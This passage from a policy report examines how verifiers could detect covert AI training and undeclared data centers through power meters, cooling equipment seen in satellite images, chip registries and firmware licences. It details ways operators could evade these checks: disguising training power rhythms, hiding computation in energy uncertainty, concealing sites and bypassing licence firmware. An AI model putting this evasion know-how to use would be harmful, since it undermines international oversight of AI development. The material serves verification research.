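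The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the chip was idle for most of that time and spent less than half an hour generating answers, so the true rate during normal service could be as high as about six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 1,100 an hour at a site with 10,000 chips, so a verifier would need to combine evidence from many chips before sending an inspector.

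The method also depends on the reference recording, which has two uses. One part teaches the program what declared work looks like, and the other sets how different the current must be to trigger an alarm. Kimpson found that mistakes in the recording could have opposite effects:

- If a type of declared work was missing from both parts, the program raised alarms on honest work. When he left out idling, it was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle.
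- If idling was missing from the first part but present in the second, the program became too tolerant. It missed all 188 training episodes and raised no alarms on declared work.
- If the recording contained training, the program could accept hidden training as normal, again without raising alarms on declared work.

A verifier would notice the constant alarms, but a program that misses training raises none, just as if the operator were honest. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording and test the program with known training. When idling was missing only from the first part, the program flagged 0.17 percent of such training, so the test would have revealed the fault. Contamination can be harder to find. In one case the program still detected ordinary training but missed training hidden alongside inference, so the test should also include training that closely resembles declared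 work.

The recording should also cover several days. In a small check, a reference from a single session flagged 29 percent of honest answer generation on other days, while the full reference, which came from several sessions, flagged 0.6 percent on the test day.

An alarm shows that the chip did something undeclared, which need not be training. Kimpson's program was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time during undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI. A classifier trained to recognise training gives a more specific answer, but it can be wrong about kinds of work that were not in its training data. When Kimpson rebuilt the classifier that Gargiulo and Kulp had trained on disguised examples, it flagged all of his declared prompt reading as training. A version trained without those examples flagged only 2.4 percent of the prompt reading but missed one hidden training run completely. Kimpson's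 setup differed from theirs, and his rebuilt classifier reached 91 percent accuracy on their recordings, compared with 97 percent for the original.

In each study, the chip-level results come from a single H200. Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters, and he did not test the disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect.

### One meter for a whole site

The 10 MW facility described at the start of this report would need about 4,300 probes to cover every chip if it used recent Nvidia racks. Metering each rack instead would take about sixty meters, and a single meter at the site's electricity supply might be enough if there were no private generation.

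A site meter receives a much less detailed signal, because power supplies smooth out the fastest changes and other jobs add their own fluctuations. It can still pick up the slower rhythm of many chips training together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* tested this in simulations. One workload accounted for 90 percent of the peak AI power, and a few small training jobs shared the rest. The verifier had to tell from five minutes of readings whether the main workload was inference or training.

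The method, which comes from sonar, allows for a rhythm that changes speed, since training steps can slow down when a chip overheats or a network link becomes congested. It divides the readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power in each piece varies at different frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second (Hz). It then looks for a frequency that remains strong from one piece to the next, and lowers the score when the frequency jumps. Inference can produce strong variation at some frequency in one piece, but rarely at nearly the same frequency throughout.

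The method detected at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, and it mistook 1 percent of inference cases for training. A simpler test for a fixed frequency worked almost as well when the rhythm was steady, detecting 98 percent of runs, but it detected only 23 percent when the rhythm drifted moderately.

#### How fast the meter must sample

A verifier could not do this with a meter that recorded one energy total every 15 minutes, because each total would include hundreds of training steps. The meter must take at least two readings a second, and each reading can average the power over no more than half a second. The simulations show how quickly detection fails outside these limits:

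| Readings per second | Averaging time per reading | Training runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | About 100% |
| 2 | None | About 100% |
| 1 | None | 33% |
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 | 1 second | 32% |

Averaging power over a full second hides a one-second cycle because each average combines the cycle's high and low parts, so the readings are nearly identical. A meter needs at least two readings per cycle to measure a rhythm correctly, so one that takes two readings a second can measure rhythms only up to 1 Hz. A faster rhythm appears in the data as a slower one, which the method can still detect. Some meters filter out fast changes to prevent this effect, and they would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover rhythms up to 1.7 Hz.

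These figures apply only to the rhythms in the simulation. A training run with one step every 20 seconds would not complete one cycle in a 16-second piece. The verifier could use longer pieces, but would then need to watch for longer and would find it harder to follow changes in speed.

#### Where the meter must sit

A meter can also miss the rhythm of the computation if equipment that smooths the power draw sits between it and the chips. Grid operators dislike rapid swings, so an honest data center may install batteries that supply extra power during the computing phase and recharge during communication. A meter between the grid and the batteries would then record a nearly constant load, but one between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries themselves, would still record the rhythm. If the batteries are inside the racks, the verifier has to measure there too.

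Software can cause a similar problem. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a program that smooths the power draw of training to protect the grid and electrical equipment. The program completely removed the training pulses on a large cluster. Moving the meter closer to the chips may not solve this, because the chips themselves draw power more evenly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* simulated partial smoothing but not a completely flat load. A rule that relied on site meters would therefore have to require operators to disclose smoothing, and might have to restrict it even though it benefits the grid.

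#### Disguised training at a site

The simulations also included eight ways of disguising training. The detector found at least 95 percent of runs in 43 of the 46 combinations of method and strength. The most effective disguise hid up to 73 percent of five-minute observations.

A verifier can improve on these results by watching for longer. Testing each five-minute period separately at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest site, since a day has 288 such periods. The study therefore combined the whole day's readings into one test with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent. This test caught 87 percent of the runs that used the strongest disguise, but more time would not necessarily have caught the rest, because in 25 of the 200 simulated runs the evidence did not grow on average as the day went on.

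The strongest disguise did not slow the chips down, but it made training less efficient. In an experiment with a language model of only 30 million parameters, the operator needed 93 percent more computation to reach the same result. Another disguise needed 267 percent more, and within six hours the day-long test had detected every run that used it. Because the model was so small, the increase for a leading model could be quite different. If the 93 percent figure held, a secret 60-day run would need either about 116 days or nearly twice as many chips.

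#### Other loads with a similar rhythm

An honest operator can also produce a training-like rhythm. The study simulated five non-training loads with a similar cycle, including a scientific program that repeated the same calculation, an oscillating power controller and inference requests that arrived at regular intervals. Three classifiers each labelled at least 97 percent of these recordings as training. Ordinary AI services could cause the same problem if, for example, a company used many chips to process a large batch of documents in identical steps.

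If two workloads draw exactly the same power at every moment, even a faster meter or a better classifier cannot distinguish them from power data alone. The verifier could keep a list of harmless recurring power patterns at each site, but would need access to the equipment to compile it. An alarm is therefore a reason to ask for job records or send an inspector, but does not prove that the operator broke a rule.

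The detection rates also depend on how realistic the simulations are. Ko and Zhu based their model of training on published measurements but could not check it against detailed readings from a large facility, which companies keep private. Their model of inference has weaker support because they designed it themselves and did not compare it with measured data. They plan to measure training on many chips with an external meter but have not yet done so, so the 96 percent figure is still a prediction about real sites.

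### How much computation ran

A rule might allow some training but limit its size. For example, a site might have permission to adapt existing models, or to train new ones below a threshold measured in FLOP. The verifier would then need to know how much computation had run, as well as whether it was training.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much extra work an operator could hide from a verifier with a perfectly accurate meter. It assumes that the declared work ran, which the verifier would have to confirm in some other way. The operator could hide work because the energy needed for one operation varies. A chip that uses 60 units of energy may have performed 50 operations at 1.2 units each or 100 at 0.6.

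Suppose a chip could perform 100 operations during the observation period, and the operator declares 50. Each declared operation uses between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy, but the verifier doesn't know the exact amount. Honest work could use up to 60 units (50 × 1.2), so the verifier can't object to a reading of 60. If the declared operations actually use only 0.8 units each, they use 40 units in total and leave 20 for hidden work. If a hidden operation can use as little as 0.5 units, those 20 units are enough for 40 hidden operations.

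The hidden work must also fit on the chip. The declared work uses half of the chip's capacity, which leaves room for 50 more operations. The energy limit is lower, so the operator can hide at most 40 operations, or 40% of the chip's capacity.

The general formula uses these symbols:

- *C* is the chip's capacity, the most operations it could perform during the observation period in the number format of the declared work.
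- *h* is utilisation, the declared operations divided by *C*.
- *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the lowest and highest possible energy costs of a declared operation.
- *q* is the lowest possible energy cost of a hidden operation.
- *S* is the overhead slack, the difference between the most and least energy the chip might use for things other than computation.
- *g* is the chip's top speed in the number format of the hidden work divided by its top speed in the declared format.
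- β is the upper bound on hidden work, as a fraction of *C*.

The two limits are:

energy limit = *h* × (*r*₂ − *r*₁) ÷ *q* + *S* ÷ (*q* × *C*)

capacity limit = (1 − *h*) × *g*

β is the smaller of the two. In the example, *h* is 0.5, *S* is zero and *g* is 1 because both kinds of work use the same format. The energy limit is 0.5 × (1.2 − 0.8) ÷ 0.5, or 0.40, and the capacity limit is 0.50, so β is 0.40.

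More declared work raises the energy limit, because the uncertainty about energy per operation applies to more operations, but it lowers the capacity limit, because less of the chip is free. The operator can choose the utilisation at which the two limits are equal, which is the worst case a verifier has to plan for. In the example, this utilisation is about 0.56, where β rises to 0.44.

#### Measurements on real chips

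Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy used per operation on Nvidia A100s, one chip at a time. The number format had the largest effect. The most energy-intensive format they tested used about 13.5 times as much energy per operation as the least intensive, because longer numbers need more circuitry. The values of the numbers changed the energy by a factor of nearly two, since some make more transistors switch than others. The chip's voltage also matters, but the researchers could not vary it and assumed a factor of about 1.5.

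The main result depends on the assumption that the verifier could confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers. A declared operation then used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and the most efficient hidden operation used 0.51. Hidden work could use 8-bit numbers, which an A100 processes twice as fast, so *g* was 2. The overhead varied by 41.2 watts. In the worst case, at a utilisation of 0.42, both limits equal 1.16.

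The bound can exceed 1 because the hidden operations use shorter numbers than the declared format, so the chip can perform more of them. In this case, the meter cannot rule out hidden work larger than the chip's entire 16-bit capacity.

The true maximum may be lower, because the calculation assumes that the declared work, the hidden work and the overhead can all use as little energy as possible at the same time, which a real chip may not achieve. In tests, the researchers hid work from the energy check using up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. For a meter that also checks the declared format, the worst case on this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16. The hidden operations that used the least energy involved only zeros and computed nothing useful.

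The bound falls as the verifier gains more information or makes stronger assumptions about the hidden work:

| Condition, added to those above | β in the worst case |
|---|---|
| The verifier has a trusted meter and can confirm the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The verifier also reruns the declared work and knows the original chip's clock speed and memory use | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as two samples of real language-model computation | 0.071 |
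| The chip was active throughout, so its overhead varied less | 0.059 |

To lower the bound to 0.34, the verifier needs the operator's program and data, similar hardware to run them on, and a way to measure the original chip's clock speed. No method for measuring clock speed from outside is ready for use, and without that measurement the bound stays near 1. The 0.34 figure also assumes that the energy used per operation differs by no more than 0.05 picojoules between the two machines. Three other A100s came close to meeting this limit, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test other chip models.

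The next reduction, to 0.071, depends on an assumption about what the operator is hiding. The researchers measured two versions of a block from a language model, and the more efficient one used about 2.5 picojoules per operation, five times as much as the least energy-intensive arithmetic. They do not claim that all useful work uses at least that much energy. A verifier worried mainly about the training of leading models could make a more cautious assumption. Such training probably uses 16-bit numbers, and if all hidden work does, the bound is 0.66 without rerunning the declared work and 0.23 with rerunning.

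#### Why recognition is easier than measurement

The timing of changes in power can be enough to identify training, even if the readings can't show how much energy each operation uses. The detector for whole sites compares the strength of different frequencies in the same few seconds of data. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier also doesn't use the absolute size of the current. If every operation suddenly used twice as much energy, the timing could remain the same and both methods could still recognise the pattern.

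A verifier calculates the amount of computation by dividing the measured energy by the energy used per operation. An error in the energy per operation produces an error in the total that a more accurate meter cannot correct. Longer observation does not help either if the uncertainty about the energy per operation stays the same, because the amount of work that could be hidden grows in proportion to the time.

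Power meters are therefore most useful where large-scale training is forbidden altogether and the operator has declared only inference. They are much less useful where the operator may train up to a fixed limit, because a small uncertainty can hide a violation. At full speed, 10,000 A100s would perform about 2.7 × 10^23 operations a day in 16-bit arithmetic. If an operator could hide 5.9% of that capacity, the hidden work would take about 63 days to reach 10^24 operations, the amount at which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would prohibit a training run.

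This calculation applies a result for one chip to a whole site, which may not be valid. An operator with many chips can choose how to divide declared and hidden work among them, and Kimpson and colleagues have not worked out how this changes the bound. Their experiments also used the A100's built-in energy readings. An external meter would include power-conversion losses and cooling, which would increase the overhead slack and leave more room for hidden work.

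## Cooling equipment and the search for undeclared facilities

A verifier can install a power meter only at a site it knows about. To find other sites, it has to look for signs visible from outside, and cooling equipment is often the clearest sign of a large site. Nearly all the electricity a facility uses becomes heat, which the cooling plant must remove about as fast as the site draws power. If the plant removes heat too slowly, temperatures rise until the chips slow down or switch off. A plant that can remove 50 MW of heat therefore can't support much more than 50 MW of equipment for long.

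Cooling capacity sets a rough upper limit on a site's computing capacity, but the actual computing capacity may be much lower if the operator has installed spare cooling units or left racks empty.

### From fans to megawatts to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts estimate a site's computing capacity from satellite images. One of its examples is a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. The image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres in diameter. The estimate takes four steps:

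1. **Cooling capacity.** Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that capacity depends closely on visible features, such as the number and diameter of the fans. Its model gives the seven towers a total capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW each.
2. **Power of the computing equipment.** Some of the heat comes from power supplies and lighting, so Epoch AI divides the cooling capacity by an overhead factor. The factor lies between 1 and the site's PUE at full load, which Epoch AI assumes to be 1.2 for Google. With a factor of 1.1, the computing equipment could draw 210.5 ÷ 1.1, or about 191 MW.
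3. **Power of the whole building.** Multiplying 191 MW by the PUE of 1.2 gives about 230 MW.
4. **Number of chips.** An H100 needs about 1.45 kW, including its share of the server and network equipment. If the building contained only H100s, 191 MW could run about 132,000 of them.

Google mostly uses its own chips, however, and computing capacity per megawatt varies widely by chip. For the whole Omaha site, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of power for computing, or about 840 per megawatt. Epoch AI expects that figure to reach nearly 2,300 per megawatt by late 2028. At a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW, or about 480 per megawatt. The same seven towers could serve about 91,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei's chips or 438,000 of Google's future mix, so an analyst who knows the power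 exactly but not the chips could still be wrong by a factor of nearly five.

#### How accurate the power estimate is

For the Omaha building, Epoch AI could compare its estimate from the image with a permit, which lists the towers' nominal water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry's standard conversion is 4,396 watts of cooling for every 3 gallons per minute, so the permit implies 211.7 MW. The estimate was within 1 percent of that.

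Most estimates are less accurate. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity can be from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on operating conditions. When Epoch AI compared the model with other evidence, such as power estimates based on a known number of chips, the predictions were 77 to 118 percent of the reference values. But Epoch AI had already used those values to adjust the model, so the error at a new site is probably larger. A further analysis by Epoch AI suggests that 80 percent of its estimates of power for computing are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the Omaha building, the range would be about 137 to 268 MW.

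Mistaking one type of cooling equipment for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI first took the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains why such mistakes are easy to make. Cooling towers have a few large fans, which are visible in images where each pixel covers 50 centimetres, but air-cooled chillers have many small fans, which can generally be told apart only at resolutions finer than 30 centimetres. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, so an image shows only the towers connected to them.

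Satellite images can also show whether the cooling equipment is running. At the Huawei site, spinning fans left coloured distortions in some images, and water vapour condensed above some of the towers. In March 2026, one building had cooling towers but no visible vapour, and a crane still stood over it. Epoch AI concluded that the building was not yet operating at full capacity. By May its fans were turning and cars were parked in front, and Epoch AI counted the building as operational.

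### Undeclared sites of three sizes

These estimates begin with a known address. Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a site can be before its cooling equipment no longer distinguishes it from ordinary buildings. They compare three sizes, using survey data on US commercial buildings:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | US commercial buildings with the same general type |
|---|---|---|---|
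| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Towers: 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of others |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or concrete pad | Central chillers: 3% |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Two to six air-conditioning units with outdoor condensers | Packaged air conditioning: 43% |

The largest of the three would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers are common on buildings at least nine times that size but rare on small ones. Those on small buildings are often compact rooftop units, while a 10 MW data center would have a row of tall towers on the ground. An analyst therefore has good reason to look more closely at a small building with so much cooling.

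At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment no longer looks out of place, because a 1 MW data center needs no more cooling than many ordinary buildings. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices use the same long, box-shaped chillers. The survey figures alone don't show that the equipment blends in, since central chillers are no more common overall than cooling towers are on smaller buildings.

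A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units look like those on a shop or small office. Aircraft and drones can photograph the units from the side in centimetre-scale detail, but the photographs would still show ordinary air conditioning. Aircraft and drones also need access to the country's airspace, which a government hiding a site could refuse.

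At 40 percent of full speed, 10,000 H100s would take about three days to perform 10^24 operations, the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. A site with 1,000 would take about a month, and one with 100 would take nearly ten months. With a limit this low, satellite images would miss sites that could break the rules within weeks.

#### Clymer's classifier

The best test of the 10 MW limit comes from a program Joshua Clymer released in 2025 to find data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

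Four sites are too few to establish where detection begins to fail. A program that could find half of all sites this small would miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on a single study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They do not report how often the program misclassified ordinary buildings as data centers, which would matter in a search of a whole country. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would produce 1,000 false leads for every million buildings.

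Some large sites also lack the visible cooling equipment that makes detection possible. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet Epoch AI says it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely. Until then, a search based on cooling equipment can miss a building well above 10 MW even if its owner has not tried to hide it.

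The amount of computing that fits below the limit is also growing. Koopmanschap and Barten treat 10 MW as equivalent to 10,000 H100s. At 1.45 kW per chip and a PUE of 1.2, a 10 MW site could run only about 5,700 actual H100s. With the 2,300 H100-equivalents per megawatt that Epoch AI expects at Omaha in 2028, the same site would hold about 19,000. A rule that defines small sites by H100-equivalents would therefore have to lower its assumed power per H100-equivalent every few years to match what satellites can detect.

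### Clues to where a site is

Analysts usually find data centers by following leads rather than searching satellite images at random. Epoch AI usually starts with a news story, a company announcement or an existing database. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts looked for newly cleared land there and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at a site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch and more useful for following construction at known sites. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about using images as a first filter. Clymer's results support their view for large sites, but a secret site would have no announcement to narrow the search.

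Cost is another obstacle. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Imaging all of China once would cost more than $140 million at the lowest price, although a government with its own satellites would not have to pay this.

Utility records can narrow the search. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data center's load stays fairly flat. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that metal smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and refrigerated warehouses also have flat loads. A flat 10 MW load is therefore a lead to check against images. Many more customers have flat loads of 1 MW, and at 100 kW there are too many to investigate individually. The verifier also needs the utility's cooperation, which it may not get if the government is helping to conceal the site.

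Building permits can contain far more detail. Data centers in the United States normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, which lists the number and size of the generators and may include blueprints and the owner's name. Generator capacity used to be a good guide to a site's peak power, but Epoch AI finds that many of the largest AI sites now have much less backup. Permits also describe what the operator plans or is allowed to build, which can differ from what it builds. In 2024 xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, but aerial photographs in 2025 showed 35. Many local governments, especially outside the United States, do not publish permits.

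Combining sources produces much better estimates. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's power, based on company reports, cooling equipment and chip counts. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. By contrast, its estimates for Colossus, which had a published capacity of 300 MW, ranged from roughly 200 to 500 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

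Employees, contractors and other informants can reveal a site that leaves no public record. A large data center needs builders, electricians, technicians and guards, any of whom might report it. A site with 1,000 chips needs fewer people and attracts less attention, so informants are also less likely to reveal smaller sites.

Other kinds of surveillance are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching. Sensors near a building can pick up the vibration of its compressors and fans, even underground, but someone must first decide where to put them. Monitoring internet traffic reveals little, because the heavy traffic between chips during training stays inside the site.

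### Chips with a known owner but no known address

Sales records can show who bought most of the world's AI chips, but not necessarily where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data covering 20.2 million chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of these, or 78 percent, to the company that owned them, but its catalogue of data centers accounted for only 15 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten call the units chips, but they appear to be H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives Epoch AI's total as 20 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's 5 million at roughly 25 percent of the world's total.

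The catalogue has since grown considerably. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put its coverage at 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, across 86 sites. By 3 December, Epoch AI estimated 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The increase mainly shows that researchers can catalogue more sites with more work. The catalogue gives priority to large data centers that opened in 2024 or later, most of them in the United States, and many of the missing sites are smaller, older or in countries that publish less. Its growth is therefore weak evidence that Epoch AI could find a site whose owner wanted to keep it secret.

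There is no comparable update for ownership. Epoch AI's data runs to the end of 2025, when five American companies held 71 percent of the total. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million H100-equivalents to a particular company, and assigned about 1.1 million of them to China as a whole and 3.4 million to a mixed group of other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that researchers could trace many of these, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100-equivalents could supply 100 undeclared sites with 10,000 each.

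The bound assumes that traced chips are where their owners say they are, which the ownership data cannot confirm. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on company disclosures, analysts' estimates and media reports, and does not track the chips' locations. Its estimate for China also leaves out smuggled chips. Even for a known importer such as Megaspeed, US officials could not match all the chips to its disclosed data centers. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate. ChinaTalk's figure, however, includes computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, so the difference does not measure smuggling.

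A reliable registry of new chips would make the search for hidden sites much easier. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that, if no new chip could leave the tracking system, inspectors would need to search for undeclared sites only when an agreement began. After that, the number of untracked chips could not grow, and the existing ones would gradually wear out or become obsolete. If chips kept leaving the system, inspectors would have to keep searching indefinitely.

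### Deliberate concealment

All these limits apply only if the operator is not trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that concealment could keep a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents secret, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. The smallest site a verifier could be confident of finding might therefore be ten or more times larger than it would be without concealment. They call their range highly uncertain because public sources do not show what intelligence agencies can detect.

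Combining different kinds of evidence also helps less against deliberate concealment. If satellite images and utility records each missed 20 percent of sites for unrelated reasons, together they would miss only 4 percent. But an operator that wants to stay hidden will try to evade both, so a site missed by satellite images is more likely to be missing from utility records too. Informants and purchase records are especially valuable because changing a building's appearance does not affect them.

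Operators could also hide data centers under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) argues that this is less likely than hiding them underground or in ordinary industrial buildings, because large training runs need constant hands-on maintenance and satellites could detect the construction.

### Whether to regulate cooling equipment

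A rule on cooling towers alone would push operators towards air-cooled chillers, which would usually raise their electricity bills. Cooling towers and chillers both have many uses outside AI. A licence requirement for chillers of the size a 1 MW data center needs would also apply to hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and operators could get around a size limit by buying several smaller units.

Cooling towers and air-cooled chillers are much more useful as evidence because anyone with a good image can count them without the operator's permission. An inspector would have to go inside to count water-cooled chillers. Both counts give only a rough estimate of the number of chips, as the Omaha example shows, but they are good enough to expose a site that declares 10 MW and has cooling for 100 MW.

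Cooling is a poor point of control. Turning off the chillers or pumps would eventually stop every chip that depends on them, whatever job it was running. But the water takes time to warm up, and in cold weather a site may barely need its chillers. Overheating could also damage the equipment. An inspector with access to the cooling plant could normally open a circuit breaker instead, which is quicker and safer.

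Liquid-cooling equipment inside the building, mainly the plates on the chips and the coolant distribution units, is a better candidate for regulation. The number of plates would be a fairly direct measure of the number of liquid-cooled processors, though some of those processors may be ordinary ones rather than accelerators. One distribution unit may serve only a few racks, so shutting it off would affect fewer jobs than shutting off a chiller. But this equipment is indoors, so it can't help anyone find an undeclared site.

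US export law controls the spray cooling in class 3A003 as a product in its own right, but not the liquid-cooled plates in AI racks. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the hardware restrictions in eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. The restrictions cover chips, chip production and chipmaking equipment, but not cooling equipment. Their comparison does not cover national export policy, so a government may have considered such a restriction.

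The case for such a control may strengthen as racks become denser. Air can cool an ordinary rack but not the latest Nvidia ones, so within the data center industry, equipment that can cool such dense racks is increasingly a sign of AI work. But scientific supercomputers use liquid cooling too. The plates, pumps and heat exchangers are also much easier to make than an advanced chip, so a country that could not import them could probably make its own.

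An operator could also avoid a licence requirement for liquid cooling by using less dense racks. Koopmanschap and Barten's container with 100 H100-equivalents needs only air conditioning. Spreading the chips out takes more space and longer network cables. The requirement would therefore make large clusters somewhat more expensive without preventing them, and the chips would need a licence anyway.

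A cheaper option would be a rule requiring manufacturers of coolant distribution units to tell the government about orders large enough to cool several megawatts of equipment, including the delivery address. Officials could compare the addresses with declared sites and investigate any that did not match. An operator that built its own units from ordinary pumps would not appear in the reports, but commercial purchases might reveal a site that had not been found in satellite images.

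## Control software, from chip firmware to the network gateway

Meters and cooling towers indicate how large a site is. The software that assigns work to the chips can also show whose job ran where, and it can stop one job while the others continue. Its weakness as evidence is that the operator installs and runs most of it. How easily an operator could falsify the records depends on the layer of software:

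| Layer | What its records contain | What it can stop | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip firmware | The chip's identity, the code it loaded, how much it has run | One chip | Anyone who breaks the chip's protections or steals a signing key |
| Server and cluster software | Users, jobs, chip-hours, chip activity | One job or one customer | The operator |
| Building controls | Power, temperature, coolant flow | A rack, a hall or the whole site | The operator |
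| Gateway at the outside connection | Fingerprints of all data sent in or out | Remote use and the export of results | An operator with a second, hidden connection |

### Inside the chip

#### Proving which code is running

When an accelerator starts, secure boot makes it reject firmware that lacks the manufacturer's digital signature. The chip can then report what it loaded by calculating a hash of the code, a short string that changes if the code changes, and signing it with the chip's private key. A verifier who knows the hash of the approved firmware can check that the two match.

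Confidential computing extends this check to the customer's program. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor designed to stop even the server's owner from reading or altering its contents, and the hardware signs a hash of the program. But the hash shows only which program is running. Someone the verifier trusts must have inspected the code to confirm that the program answers users' questions and does not train a model.

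The H100 supports confidential computing on a single chip, but large training runs use thousands of chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that the H100 has hardware to encrypt its traffic with the server's main processor, but that protecting a job on several chips would probably require similar hardware on the links between them. Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy calls the existing technologies a patchwork and, in the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposed extending them to a whole data center and adding security cameras that outsiders could access.

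Chipmakers designed these features to protect customers who share a cloud, so they did not design them to withstand attacks by the chip's owner. Ansari cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that the features do not protect the chip's operation from physical attack. Attackers repeatedly succeeded against Intel's older version, SGX, even without physical attacks.

#### Licences that run out

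A chip can also refuse to work without current permission. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, described a simple version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. The regulator signs a small file containing the chip's number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. The chip then follows four steps:

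1. It looks for a stored licence when it starts or when its allowance runs out.
2. It checks the regulator's signature, the chip number, and that the licence number is higher than any it has already used.
3. It records the licence number in memory that the owner cannot easily change, and adds the allowance to its meter.
4. It counts down as it works, and at zero it stops computing until it has another valid licence.

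Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last an H100 six to seven days at a typical speed of about 1.8 billion cycles per second. A regulator that wanted to stop a training run would refuse the next licence and wait for the current one to expire. Over a full licence period, 10,000 H100s at 40 percent of full speed could perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

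Shorter licences would reduce the delay but use up the chip's memory faster. The most secure place to record used licences is a set of microscopic fuses that nobody can reset, and Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one of 100 fuses, a chip with a five-year life would need licences lasting 18 days on average. Switching the chip off would also forfeit the rest of its current licence. Alternatively, the chip could request a new signature each time it starts and include a random number in the request, as in attestation.

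The owner could cheat by installing older firmware without the licence check, but the H100 can prevent this by recording the lowest version it will accept. The owner could also stockpile licences, so the regulator would ask for signed proof that a chip had used its earlier ones. Physically tampering with the meter is harder to prevent, but also hard to repeat on thousands of chips. The most serious risk is a flaw in firmware that the manufacturer has already signed, because anyone who kept a chip on that version could exploit the flaw indefinitely.

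Petrie estimated that developers could build a robust version in about six months and deploy it within a year. For chips already sold, the owner would have to install the update. Petrie suggested making installation a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment in future export decisions, but neither gives a buyer who obtained the chips illegally much reason to install it.

A later design by Petrie, which Ansari describes, builds the licence check into the chip's circuits. Thousands of small security blocks would each disable part of the chip when the allowance ran out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would use about 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that blocks this small have room for defences against attackers who manipulate the chip's voltage or analyse its power draw to extract secrets.

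#### The dispute over off-switches

Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switches and opposes adding them. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in way to disable chips would create a single point of failure and help hackers. He distinguished such a mechanism from features like remotely wiping a lost phone, which the owner controls.

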